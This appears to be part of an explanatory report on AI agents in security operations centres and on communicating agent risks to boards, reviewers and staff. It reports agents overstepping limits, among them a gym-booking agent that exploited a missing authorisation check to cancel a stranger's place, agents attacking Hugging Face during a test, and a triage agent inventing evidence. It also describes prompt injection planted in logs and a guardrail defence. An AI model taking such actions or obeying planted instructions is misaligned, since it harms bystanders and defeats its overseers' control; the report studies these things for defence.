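In the Medicare case, blaming the staff who checked the inbox once a day would explain only about a day and a half of the 88 days before the portal went offline. A wider analysis would cover why an agent without full safeguards could reach live government sites, why nobody at OpenAI noticed at the time, why the portal's server accepted the agent's commands, and why OpenAI relied on a public inbox when it has an Australian team. The government's review may have answered some of these questions, but the government released only the recommendations, not the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI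 Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a blog post that cites the Guardian.

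## What changes when security analysts use agents themselves?

The security analysts who would stop a compromised procurement agent increasingly use agents themselves, so they also have to review agents' work. Their agents read text that attackers may have written, and some can lock staff out of their accounts.

### From alert to response

Work in a security operations center (SOC) begins with an alert, which detection software raises when activity matches a rule, for example when one account logs in from two distant countries within an hour. In triage, an analyst decides whether the alert is harmless, as most are, or needs investigation. Investigators then search logs, devices and databases of known threats to find out what happened and how far it has spread. If the attack is real, the team contains it, for example by disconnecting a computer or disabling an account, then repairs the damage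 and writes a report.

Agents can help analysts at each stage of handling an incident. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) lists ranking alerts, combining logs into an explanation of an incident, drafting updates for executives, proposing ways to contain an attack, and running several prepared responses at once. An agent that disables the wrong account stops a person's work immediately, whereas a poor summary does harm only once somebody relies on it.

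### Evidence that the attacker wrote

Limiting what an agent reads can reduce the risk of prompt injection, but a SOC can't restrict its agent as much as a company can restrict a procurement agent, because the SOC's agent has to examine suspicious emails, files and log entries. An instruction hidden in one of these might make the agent ignore an intrusion or act against an innocent user.

*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) proposes limiting what such an agent can do after it has been fooled. The agent can only choose from a short list of actions, such as blocking a network address, quarantining a file or disabling a user. Ordinary software outside the model checks the choice and writes the command, so a hidden instruction can't make the agent invent a new command. But the agent can still choose the wrong user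 and disable a doctor's account, for example, because disabling a user is an allowed action.

Koutidis and colleagues also added a second check, in which a model screens the text for hidden instructions. They tested the system on 200 hostile log entries and 1,000 ordinary ones. Without this protection, the model recognised 25% of the hostile entries. With it, the system caught 94.5% and wrongly blocked one ordinary entry, but the median time rose from 0.3 seconds to 14 seconds. Eleven hostile entries still got through, and a real attacker can keep trying. The researchers, most of whom work for a security company, call the evaluation preliminary. They built the hostile entries from general collections of harmful requests to chatbots, which may be easier to spot than an instruction written for one particular SOC.

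### Why practitioners keep the main decisions

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations, including analysts, engineers, managers and people who test defences by attacking them. All had used language models. They described 15 uses, some already in operation and others only imagined, which fall into six groups:

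| Group | Examples | A concern participants raised |
|---|---|---|
| Security engineering | Writing tools and detection rules | The model may confuse one product with another |
| Detection | Spotting unusual activity or phishing | An alarm shouldn't depend on chance |
| Analysis | Triage, searching for hidden intruders | The model doesn't know what is normal here |
| Response | Planning, acting, writing reports | A wrong action can interrupt the business |
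| Communication | Summaries for executives | The benefit is modest |
| Knowledge | Summarising threat news, explaining unfamiliar logs, training recruits | Juniors, who gain most, are least able to spot errors |

Participants generally thought language models were useful and practical for writing reports and summaries. Most rejected them for core decisions such as detecting attacks and analysing incidents, mainly because the models lacked context. One manager's whole team knew about the nightly backups, but their model had not been given this information. It kept flagging the backups as suspicious because large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft.

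Participants rated over-reliance as the greatest risk. One manager said it might develop gradually, as an analyst skips one check because the tool has been working well, then skips another, until the model is making decisions that nobody meant to hand over. Participants blamed over-reliance on inexperience, workload, exhaustion and persuasive explanations. They also thought analysts feel less personally responsible for a decision they share with a machine. These practitioners worried about an attack that a trusted model had dismissed, whereas SOC staff used to worry mostly about wasting time on false alarms.

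A majority therefore wanted models to err towards raising an alarm and leave the final judgement to a person. That makes sense for one alert, but over a whole day it refills the queue and tires the person making those judgements.

Thurner and colleagues report opinions from interviews held between January 2025 and April 2026, so some of the complaints concern models that newer ones have since surpassed. A newer model would still lack information about the backups unless someone gave it the schedule. Nearly every participant mentioned letting the model look things up in the organisation's own documents, but only one reported doing so.

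### An agent in a university SOC

Fieldwork can show how analysts use an agent during a shift, which interviews can't. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months of fieldwork in a university SOC, where two doctoral students worked as analysts and built a triage agent. The agent looks up suspicious addresses, finds the device and its owner, and drafts a report in the SOC's usual format. It can read the SOC's systems but not change them, so a failed run only wastes some time.

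Other analysts could use the agent during the last four months, but most ignored it at first. They didn't trust its written reports that an outside service had flagged an address, because the model might have made them up. The researchers then used ordinary software to capture a screenshot of each lookup. Analysts processed three tickets (records of individual alerts) with the agent in the four weeks before this change and 105 in the nine weeks after it.

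The 108 tickets show what six analysts accepted:

- They reused some or all of the agent's text in 98 tickets (91%).
- They kept its recommended action, which was sometimes to do nothing, in 74 (69%).
- They filed the same verdict of benign, uncertain or malicious in 72 (67%).

Analysts often used the agent's evidence but made their own decision. Of the 40 alerts that the agent called uncertain, they closed 26 as benign. Fifteen of those came from one rule about a tool that an analyst at a university would know students commonly run on their own devices. Analysts also caught the agent's errors. In one ticket, the agent named a suspicious web address that appeared nowhere in its evidence, and the analyst discovered the error by asking where the address had come from.

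A screenshot can't expose every mistake. In another ticket, the agent reported that a computer was infected after it mistook a malware sample in the alert's background documentation for something found on the machine. The agent had looked the sample up in a threat database, and a screenshot of that page would have been genuine, but it wouldn't have been evidence that the computer was infected.

The agent called 38 alerts benign, and the analysts agreed every time. Banstola and colleagues take the analysts' edits and corrections as a sign against blind trust in the agent, which seems fair for the alerts it called malicious or uncertain. For the benign ones, we can't tell whether the analysts checked carefully or made the same mistake as the agent, because nobody independent reinvestigated those alerts. Even if someone had confirmed all 38, the true rate of wrongly dismissed attacks could still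 be as high as about 8%.

The three heaviest users thought the agent saved them time, and the researchers estimated the saving at 30–50% by comparing recorded times with the analysts' own guesses of how long the work took by hand. One analyst's median time with the agent was 7.6 minutes, compared with a guess of 15 minutes by hand. Another's median was 20.6 minutes, longer than the 8 minutes they had guessed for a routine ticket.

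These results may not apply to other SOCs. The analysts chose which tickets to give the agent, managers offered it only to experienced staff, and the researchers kept changing it during the trial. The people who built the agent also judged its usefulness.

### Tools built inside a company

*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar project at a multinational company. Two researchers spent six months with the company's security operations center and built three tools. The first tool writes database queries for searching logs, the second finds computers that have stopped reporting to the security system, and the third drafts an explanation of an incident's cause.

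The query tool did badly at first. It had learned mostly from a vendor's published examples, and because it couldn't take in the details of an alert, it filled the gaps with generic or invented values. Analysts used it more after the researchers added a separate box for log entries and the SOC's director told staff to contribute examples from their own work.

The tool for finding silent computers had a different problem. The company's AI governance team had not approved a model that could query other internal systems on its own, so analysts had to supply the data by hand, which removed much of the benefit. A new proposal was still unapproved when the project ended. This frustrated the researchers, but it also shows a governance team limiting a tool to the access it had approved.

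Analysts treated the tools' output as provisional. They compared it with what they already knew, looked at whether similar questions got similar answers, and considered whether checking it took longer than doing the work themselves. Hahn and colleagues did not measure how often the output was right, and they caution that one SOC may not represent others. The two embedded studies also share two senior researchers and a method, so their findings are not fully independent.

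The studies make a good case for using agents to gather evidence and draft reports. They offer very little evidence about agents that take action, because the university's agent couldn't act and the company's tools mostly wrote text.

### A missed attack and a locked-out doctor

Suppose a hospital's SOC agent makes two mistakes in one night. It closes an alert about a stolen administrator password as harmless, and it disables a night-shift doctor's account because her login looked unusual.

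Nobody notices when an agent mistakenly closes an alert about a real intrusion, because the alert disappears from the queue. Requiring analysts to approve every closure would send them back to reading a long list of mostly harmless alerts, which people do badly and which the agent was supposed to reduce. Checking closed alerts later is still worthwhile, because the intruder may remain in the system for weeks.

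The SOC should recheck a sample of the alerts its agent closes. If the agent closes 2,000 alerts a month, including four real attacks, and analysts reopen 100 at random, they have about a 19% chance of picking at least one of the four. Random samples are better for estimating the agent's error rate than for catching a particular intruder, so analysts should also reopen every closed alert about administrators, payment approvers and other accounts that attackers especially want. Analysts should recheck each case from the original logs, without seeing the agent's verdict. If they find a missed attack, they should reopen similar cases.

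A doctor whose account is wrongly locked notices immediately, because she can't see a patient's allergies or order a drug. An analyst who samples the case days later will be too late to help her. Restoring her account the next day may not undo the harm to her patient. One analyst in Thurner and colleagues' study argued that a wrongly locked account is no great problem because an administrator can unlock it the next day, which may be true in an office.

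Wrong lockouts could also be common, even with a fairly accurate agent. Suppose a team gets 1,000 alerts a month about possibly stolen accounts, and ten of the accounts really are stolen. An agent that recognises nine of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest will disable about 29 accounts, about 20 of which belong to innocent people. Preferring false alarms to missed attacks is therefore dangerous when the agent can disable accounts, though it is sensible when an alarm only creates a ticket.

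The agent should lock out a clinician only after an analyst has called the ward and approved it. If the hospital decides it can't wait for approval, it needs a way to restore access within minutes, with someone answering the phone all night. The agent may only need to end the doctor's current session and require a new login with her hardware key, which would take her a few seconds and shut out a thief who has only her password.

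### When an attack is faster than approval

The main argument for letting an agent act alone is that it can respond faster. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that attackers use AI to shorten the time between discovering a weakness and exploiting it, so defenders get less warning. Its advice of 11 August added that AI agents might themselves find and exploit weaknesses in online services quickly and on a large scale (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). If a malicious program reaches another computer every 30 seconds and an analyst takes ten minutes to read and approve an agent's request, the program reaches 20 more computers before the agent can act. The delay could be much longer at night, when the only analyst is on call but asleep. Security chiefs in Thurner and colleagues' study regarded automation as essential because of the number of alerts.

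On 24 July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) wrote that agents could greatly strengthen cyber defence. Its advice, which makes no exception for emergencies, was much the same as the joint guidance: starting with low-risk uses, extending autonomy in stages, having people approve high-impact actions, and being able to reverse what an agent did.

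The Australian Signals Directorate's earlier guidance on cyber defence is harder to apply. It recommends approval for any "high impact or state-changing" action, but also suggests running prepared responses at machine speed while people oversee the high-impact decisions. Read literally, the first recommendation would make even blocking a single network address wait for approval, because it changes a system's state.

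The two recommendations fit together if people approve the response before the attack. One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that his or her SOC releases a playbook, a written plan for responding to a type of incident, only after at least two people have agreed to it. An organisation could do the same for a few narrow actions that it can easily reverse, and let the agent use them without asking again. For the hospital, the list might look like this:

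| Action | May the agent act alone? | Limit or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Block one outside address | Yes | The block ends after an hour unless an analyst extends it |
| Disconnect one office laptop | Yes | At most three an hour, and an analyst hears about each one immediately |
| End a clinician's session and require a new login | Yes | Once per shift |
| Disable a clinician's account | No | An analyst calls the ward first |
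| Disconnect a medical device or a whole network | No | The duty security lead and a senior clinician decide together |

In the example of the spreading program, the agent could disconnect the first laptop after about 15 seconds, before the program reached another computer. If the analyst then takes ten minutes to decide on any larger step, the delay will do much less harm. The limits matter because an attacker may try to trick the agent into attacking its own organisation. If the agent can disconnect only three laptops an hour, an attacker can't use a planted instruction to make it shut down the hospital.

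This doesn't recover all the lost speed. An intruder who already controls a medical device or a clinician's account benefits from the exemption, and some attacks will need a drastic response before anyone answers the phone. Giving the agent wider powers would help in those cases, but the agent would use them far more often on false alarms. Paying a second person to be on call seems better for a hospital. A company whose computers run nothing urgent could reasonably give its agent wider powers, because it would lose only a few hours of work in a needless shutdown.

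### Keeping analysts' skills

If an attacker compromises the SOC's own agent and the SOC has to stop it, analysts will have to investigate by hand, probably at a busy time. They also need to know the work well enough to catch the agent's errors on ordinary days.

The three SOC studies give reasons to worry about those skills, but none tested how well analysts worked without the agent before and after months of using it. One of Thurner and colleagues' participants predicted that a generation of analysts would become unable to work without language models, and compared this with how few people can still read a paper map. In the university SOC, where the researchers called their agent the Companion, one analyst said near the end of the trial, "I don't work tickets without the Companion". That could be dependence or just a sensible preference for a faster tool. The same analyst also said the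 agent took over the boring procedural work and left more time for deeper analysis, which could improve skills.

Relying on agents may harm new staff more than experienced analysts, because new staff haven't yet learned to investigate on their own. A recruit in Hahn and colleagues' study began investigations with the tool that explains an incident's cause, and thought it could help to train others. The tool may well show beginners what a good investigation looks like, but it may also give them the answer before they have worked out which questions to ask. The university avoided part of this problem by offering its agent only to analysts with at least six months' experience.

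The simplest precaution is regular practice without the agent. Based on the fastest analyst's times at the university, handling ten tickets a week by hand would take about 75 extra minutes. The SOC could schedule this for a quiet shift and include some difficult cases, because routine tickets would mostly give analysts practice at copying addresses between screens.

Analysts can also write down their own verdict on some alerts before they open the agent's. This takes less time than a full manual investigation and stops the agent's answer from shaping their first impression. It also records disagreements, so the SOC can investigate which verdict was right. Analysts need to see the raw evidence first, since a verdict based on the agent's summary isn't very independent.

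Junior analysts could start with old cases whose outcome the SOC knows, investigate them by hand, and then compare their reasoning with the agent's and with a senior colleague's. Including the colleague matters because senior staff learn from a junior's questions what the junior hasn't understood. They lose some of that when juniors take their questions to a searchable knowledge tool instead, although an engineer in Thurner and colleagues' study was pleased that this left senior staff free for more important work.

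These three precautions are reasonable, but none of the SOC studies tested whether they preserve skill. A SOC could start to test this by giving each analyst ten unfamiliar cases to work without the agent every six months and comparing the team's results over time. As with planted requests, the pooled results would be more informative than any one analyst's. A decline across the team would be a good reason to schedule more work without the agent.

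## How should the risks be explained to people who are not AI specialists?

Most of the people whose decisions affect agents can't open the logs and check what an agent did, as a SOC analyst can, so they depend on someone else's explanation. A board member who has never seen an approval request may decide whether to pay for more reviewers, and a lawyer may have to decide whether to report an incident. A poor explanation can lead them to pay for the wrong protection or ignore a real problem.

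### What each person has to decide

The person explaining a risk should start from what the listener has to decide or do, because that determines which details matter.

| Audience | Decision or task | What they need to know | What they can usually skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board member | How much loss and delay to accept, and what to fund | The size of a plausible loss, how well present checks work, and what better ones cost | How a language model works |
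| Finance reviewer | Whether to approve this request | What it would change, and which evidence the requester couldn't have written | Statistics about agents in general |
| Lawyer | Whether a legal duty applies, and by when | What happened, when the organisation found out, and which facts nobody has confirmed | Predictions about future AI |
| Policy officer | Which actions need approval, and whose | How each action can go wrong, and how long it stays reversible | The exact commands the agent runs |
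| Ordinary employee | What an agent may have access to, and when to report a problem | Which tasks the company allows, and whom to tell | Other departments' approval rules |

A fact can matter to one person and not to another. The reviewer should remember the two-day wait before payment, because it limits the time she has to correct a mistake. The board needs to hear about it only if someone proposes to shorten it.

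### Finding out what people already believe

People who have never had AI agents explained to them still have ideas about how agents work. Risk communication researchers call these ideas a mental model. *The Pesticide Risk Beliefs Inventory* contrasts the mental-models method with older approaches, which assumed that an audience knew nothing and needed only numbers.

*Communicating Arsenic's Risks* describes how one team used the method for arsenic in food and water. The researchers interviewed scientists and officials about how exposure happens, interviewed community members about what they believed, and compared the two. As they learned, they used the findings to build and evaluate a website. Expert interviews aren't always necessary. For *A qualitative study of the knowledge, attitudes, and behaviors of people exposed* to diesel exhaust at work, researchers took the expert view from published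 literature.

The manufacturer with the procurement agent could use the method like this:

1. **Write down how the harm happens.** Security staff and an experienced reviewer agree on one page about how a false change of bank details could get through.
2. **Ask people what they believe.** The interviewer starts with an open question, such as "What happens after the agent drafts a change?" Asking "Did you know the email could be fake?" would give away the answer.
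3. **Correct the gaps that matter.** An employee who thinks the agent is a search engine is wrong, but this may do no harm. A reviewer who thinks the agent has already checked the account with the bank may not call the supplier.
4. **Test the message.** People who haven't seen it before read it and then decide what to do with a sample request. Asking whether they found it clear isn't enough, because they may have clearly understood the wrong thing.

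The interviews can be a small project. *Creating Effective, Evidence-Based Video Communication of Public Health Science (COVCOM Study)*, a plan for research on pandemic messages in Norway, recommends a small but diverse sample of about 10 to 15 people. If one in five employees holds a mistaken belief, the chance of hearing it at least once in 12 interviews is about 93%. For a belief held by one in 20, the chance is 46%. A dozen interviews can therefore reveal the common mistakes, but they are too few to estimate how common each one is.

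These examples all come from health and environmental research. The method should work for agents too, since it depends little on the type of hazard. But the page from step 1 will go out of date much faster, because agents get new features every few months.

### Numbers, and words like "likely"

Suppose the company buys software that flags suspicious changes to bank details. A memo states that 0.2% of changes are fraudulent, and that the software flags 90% of the fraudulent changes and 5% of the legitimate ones. Many readers would conclude that a flagged change is probably fraudulent.

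Counting the changes gives a different impression. Of 10,000 changes, 20 are fraudulent. The software flags 18 of those, along with 499 of the 9,980 honest ones, so only about one in 29 of the 517 flagged changes is fraudulent. Someone who knows this won't accuse a supplier because of a flag, or decide that the software is broken after ten false alarms.

The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage tested this kind of rewording on students in 1995. The students reasoned correctly on 16% of problems stated in percentages and 46% of those stated as counts. Even with counts, more than half of the answers were wrong, so the memo should also state the conclusion.

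Counts have to share a denominator, because "two in 1,000" and "six in 1,000" are easier to compare than "one in 500" and "one in 167". A board may also want to know how often to expect a loss. If the company handles 250 changes of bank details a year, a fraud rate of two in 1,000 means about one attempt every two years.

Words for probability are imprecise. In 1951, American intelligence officers agreed to describe an attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". When one of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. Writers who have an estimate should therefore put it beside the word, as in "likely (about seven in ten)". If they don't have one, they should say so, because making up a number is worse than admitting they don't know.

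Neither finding comes from research on AI or cyber security, and Kent's is an anecdote about one group of officials. Still, writing "seven in ten" takes little effort, and a board is unlikely to be worse off for reading it.

### Does frightening people help?

Security staff may hope that a frightening story will make their colleagues careful. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined experiments from 127 articles, with 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared the attitudes, intentions or behaviour of people who received a frightening message with those of people who received a milder message or none.

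On average, the frightening messages moved people towards the advice by 0.29 standard deviations, which is a fairly small effect. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who had seen a frightening message would be more in line with the advice than one who hadn't about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the messages did nothing.

Fear appeals had a larger average effect when they told people that the advised action works or that they could do it (0.43) than when they didn't (0.21). High fear seemed to work no better than moderate fear. The difference was −0.05 in the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, though the 95% interval of −0.34 to 0.24 leaves room for a real difference either way. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, which counts against the common warning that scaring people makes them stop listening.

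The effect was also larger for actions people take once (0.43) than for repeated ones (0.21). A frightening story might therefore do more to persuade a board to approve a budget than to get a reviewer to keep calling every supplier for the next three years. This inference is tentative because it compares different studies, which may have differed in other ways.

The kind of reassurance people get also matters. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) examined two kinds across 158 comparisons with 19,736 people. Fear appeals had an average effect of 0.35 when they explained that the advised action works and 0.18 when they didn't. Telling people that they were able to do it made no clear difference (0.29 with, 0.31 without). The two reviews aren't independent, since Albarracín worked on both and the later one reused just over half of the earlier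 one's samples. For the reviewer, the result suggests that "the call works because the criminal doesn't answer that phone" is a better message than "you can do this", though she still needs to know which number to call.

Most of this evidence is about health. Tannenbaum and colleagues' samples include 202 on health messages, and their list of topics has no category for cyber security. Security researchers' own studies have had less consistent results. *A Test of Protection Motivation Theory in the Information Security Literature* (Mou, Cohen and colleagues) combines 92 studies and describes earlier findings as "often inconsistent and inconclusive". *Examining the Differential Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Information Security Management* (Lowry, Moody and colleagues, 2023) describes the research as fragmented and sometimes conflicting.

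*When information security depends on font size* reports a security experiment with nearly 1,500 participants in five groups. A conspicuous warning about a serious threat produced more fear and stronger intentions than an inconspicuous warning about a mild one, but differences between the groups accounted for only about 2% of the variation in intentions.

People who intend to act on a warning may not do so. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* covers 54 articles, only one of which measured behaviour. In that study, a frightening flipchart about tetanus led to no more vaccinations than one without the fear appeal. A company should therefore check how often reviewers call suppliers after a briefing, rather than ask whether they intend to. The review is not about supervising AI agents, so the company would be testing something new.

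### A government notice about a gym class

On 10 August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that a man named Andrew had asked an AI agent to book a gym class. He was using OpenClaw, a free program that lets an AI model carry out tasks on its own, with Anthropic's Claude as the model. The agent found a way to book classes further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked the agent whether he could move up. The agent cancelled the place of the person at the top of the list and couldn't restore it.

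The Australian Signals Directorate published a notice the next day. It is a useful model because it covers the event, then the risk, then advice, in a few short paragraphs.

A good explanation gives the event's source and date and describes it in restrained language. The Australian Signals Directorate describes "unapproved modifications" to a booking system, whereas Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) calls the event "Australia's first known autonomous AI hack". GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) repeats most of the Directorate's notice almost word for word but introduces the event as an "AI-related cyber incident", a label the Directorate didn't use. No Australian regulator or police force had publicly called it an attack, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's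 Reservation*.

The Directorate then calls this risk specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves an objective but conflicts with what the user intended. The definition helps readers with no interest in gyms see that an agent could do the same with a delivery schedule.

The Directorate gives separate advice to each audience. It again advises individuals to keep to low-risk uses, and recommends human approval, particularly where other people may be affected. It also warns organisations that run online services, and advises software developers to scan for weaknesses and check who is using their services.

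Some of the Directorate's advice could be more precise. It recommends "appropriate authentication processes", which check who is logging in but not what they may do. In a message quoted in Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (2026), the agent said the problem was a lack of authorisation checks when users cancel other people's reservations. If Andrew's agent was using his own account, a stronger login would have confirmed that the account was his and still let the agent cancel a stranger's place.

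Engadget also asks how Andrew, who only wanted a gym class, could have used the agent more responsibly. A practical answer would be to let the agent read the timetable freely but make it ask before it books or cancels anything. An ordinary reader might not infer this from the Directorate's advice to keep a human in the loop.

The notice also leaves out how uncertain the story is. The Directorate doesn't state whether it checked the ABC's report. Entrepreneur's *A Man Asked His AI Assistant to Book a Gym Class* reports that Anthropic declined to comment and that the booking software company wouldn't discuss specific security matters. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* reports that Andrew works for a company that sells AI products to other businesses. That is a reason to want confirmation, though it doesn't make his account false.

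The Directorate writes that the agent's action "achieved the task". But according to the message Engadget quotes, Andrew had moved only from fourth to third, while IBTimes UK reports that he took first place. The Directorate also doesn't say in the notice how often agents do this, or what limits Andrew had set. It could have covered most of these gaps with one more sentence: "This account comes from one news report, and we don't know how common such behaviour is."

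### The same risk in three messages

Each person needs a different message about the supplier's change of bank details. The three invented versions below all include the event, its consequence, what is uncertain and one action.

**For a board member:**

> A criminal could pose as a supplier and ask us to pay into a new account. If our AI purchasing agent drafted the change and a reviewer approved it, we could lose a whole payment, such as the £64,000 due on Friday. We have found no such fraud in our last 500 changes, but the true rate could be as high as six in 1,000. Can you confirm that we will pay late rather than skip the phone check?

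**For a finance reviewer:**

> This request would send the supplier's payments to a new account, starting with £64,000 on Friday. It may be false even if the email and the agent's summary look right, and you can't tell from this screen. Call the supplier on the number we had before the request arrived. A criminal who controls the supplier's email probably can't answer that phone.

**For a policy officer:**

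> Our AI agent drafts changes to suppliers' bank details based on emails from outsiders. Reviewers check each change by calling the supplier's number on file, so anyone who alters that number first could defeat the check and take the payment. We don't know whether this has happened here. We ask that changes to suppliers' phone numbers require the same approval as changes to their bank details.

The explanation for the board member includes a request to decide whether the company will tolerate late payments, since only senior people can make that commitment and a reviewer can't make it on her own. The fraud rate is left out of the reviewer's explanation because it wouldn't help her judge whether this particular request is honest.

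A vague version might read:

> AI agents may present certain risks to payment integrity. Staff should remain vigilant and exercise appropriate judgement.

Nobody could disagree with this message or act on it. It doesn't describe what might happen or who would lose money, and a reviewer who approves everything could sincerely believe she is being vigilant. After a fraud, the company could point to the message as a warning even though it hadn't helped anyone avoid the loss.

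An alarmist version might read:

> A rogue AI has already hacked a gym, and people miss 86% of dangerous AI actions. Our payments could be next, and one careless click could destroy this company.

The 86% comes from Anthropic's coding study and isn't a rate for accounts departments. The gym's agent wasn't trying to take anyone's money, and losing £64,000 probably wouldn't destroy the manufacturer. The message also blames the person who clicks without telling her what to do instead. It might still frighten people into paying attention for a while, but they may be slower to believe the next warning once they learn that the number was misleading.

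### Common misunderstandings

**"A person approves everything, so the agent is safe."** Approval prevents only the harm that the reviewer notices and has the power to stop. If the company has tested its reviewers with planted false requests, it can report the result, such as "our reviewers caught 14 of 20 false requests last quarter". If it hasn't, it should say that nobody has measured how many they catch. It should also mention what protects the money when a reviewer misses something, such as the two-day wait. Otherwise people may wrongly conclude that human approval is worthless.

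The rate at which AI agents misbehave in a test doesn't show how often they will misbehave in everyday use, because researchers often design tests to bring out rare or extreme behaviour. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, they were taking a test meant to measure their maximum cyber capability, according to the Australian Signals Directorate. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, agents took unsanctioned actions in about 8% of runs, but a company that runs its procurement agent 1,000 times shouldn't expect 80 attacks. It also shouldn't dismiss the result, because the test showed what some agents can do under those conditions.

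News coverage can also make an event seem more common than it is. Many outlets carried the gym story, but they were retelling the ABC's report. The OECD's AI incident monitor also lists it, with a summary written by AI, as *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026). Counting such entries gives the number of reported events. Calculating a rate would also require the number of tasks agents carried out without an incident, which no news report records.

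An agent's apology doesn't prove that it knew it was wrong, felt regret, or will behave differently next time. A language model can produce an apology because apologies usually follow mistakes in the text it learned from. IBTimes UK reports that Andrew's agent apologised and wrote that it should have tested the move before making it for real. An incident report should state what people can check in the logs, such as "the agent cancelled another customer's place", and avoid claims about what the agent wanted, such as "the agent wanted to help Andrew jump the queue".

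Metaphors can cause the same confusion. In *AI Genie in the Wild*, Schneier (2026) treats the gym case as a real example of what was once a hypothetical in his talks about "AI genies". The comparison is a quick way to explain that a system may grant a request in a way nobody wanted. But genies in stories often have a will of their own, so anyone using the comparison should add that the gym case doesn't show that the agent had one.

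None of this makes the harm less serious. The stranger lost their place whatever was or wasn't going on inside the agent.

### A one-page report for the board

A board that hears about agents only after an incident can't tell whether oversight is getting better or worse. One page every three months could cover five measures. The figures here are invented:

| Measure | This quarter | How it can mislead |
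|---|---|---|
| Planted test requests caught | 14 of 20 (last quarter 12 of 20) | The rise may be chance, or the new requests may have been easier |
| Review load | Median of 45 requests per reviewer per day, with a peak of 190 | The median hides the worst days, and a lower load may mean that more actions run without review |
| Time to stop an agent | 4 minutes in a rehearsal | It leaves out the time needed to notice the problem, and a weekend may be slower |
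| Agents without an owner | 3 of 41 | It misses agents that nobody has registered |
| Unresolved incidents | 2, the older open for 37 days | Staff may have closed cases too early or stopped reporting them |

Twenty planted requests are too few to reveal a small change in the catch rate, so the board shouldn't praise anyone for two more catches or demand an explanation if next quarter's score falls back to 12. Combining four quarters would give the board 80 requests and a much better estimate, as long as the requests stay about equally difficult.

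Some figures can get worse because the company has become better at finding problems. If security staff search the network and find six forgotten agents, the reported number of agents without an owner rises from three to nine, even though the company now knows more about its agents. Making problems easier to report may also increase the number of recorded incidents. The board should ask what changed before it treats either rise as a failure.

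A low incident count, by contrast, can leave out breaches that staff haven't discovered yet. In the Medicare case, Services Australia didn't know about the breach for 84 days, so a quarterly report during that time could have shown no incidents. The page should give the date of each incident and the date staff discovered it.

Targets would make some of these figures less reliable. Managers who earn a bonus for having no unresolved incidents have a reason to close cases early, and those who earn one for a high catch rate may prefer planted requests that are easy to spot. Someone outside the agent's business team, such as internal audit, should therefore choose the planted requests and compile the page.

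Below the table, the report should include a request for any decision the board has to make. For these figures, the request might read, "On six days this quarter, reviewers received more requests than they could read properly. Should we hire another reviewer, or let the agent do less?"
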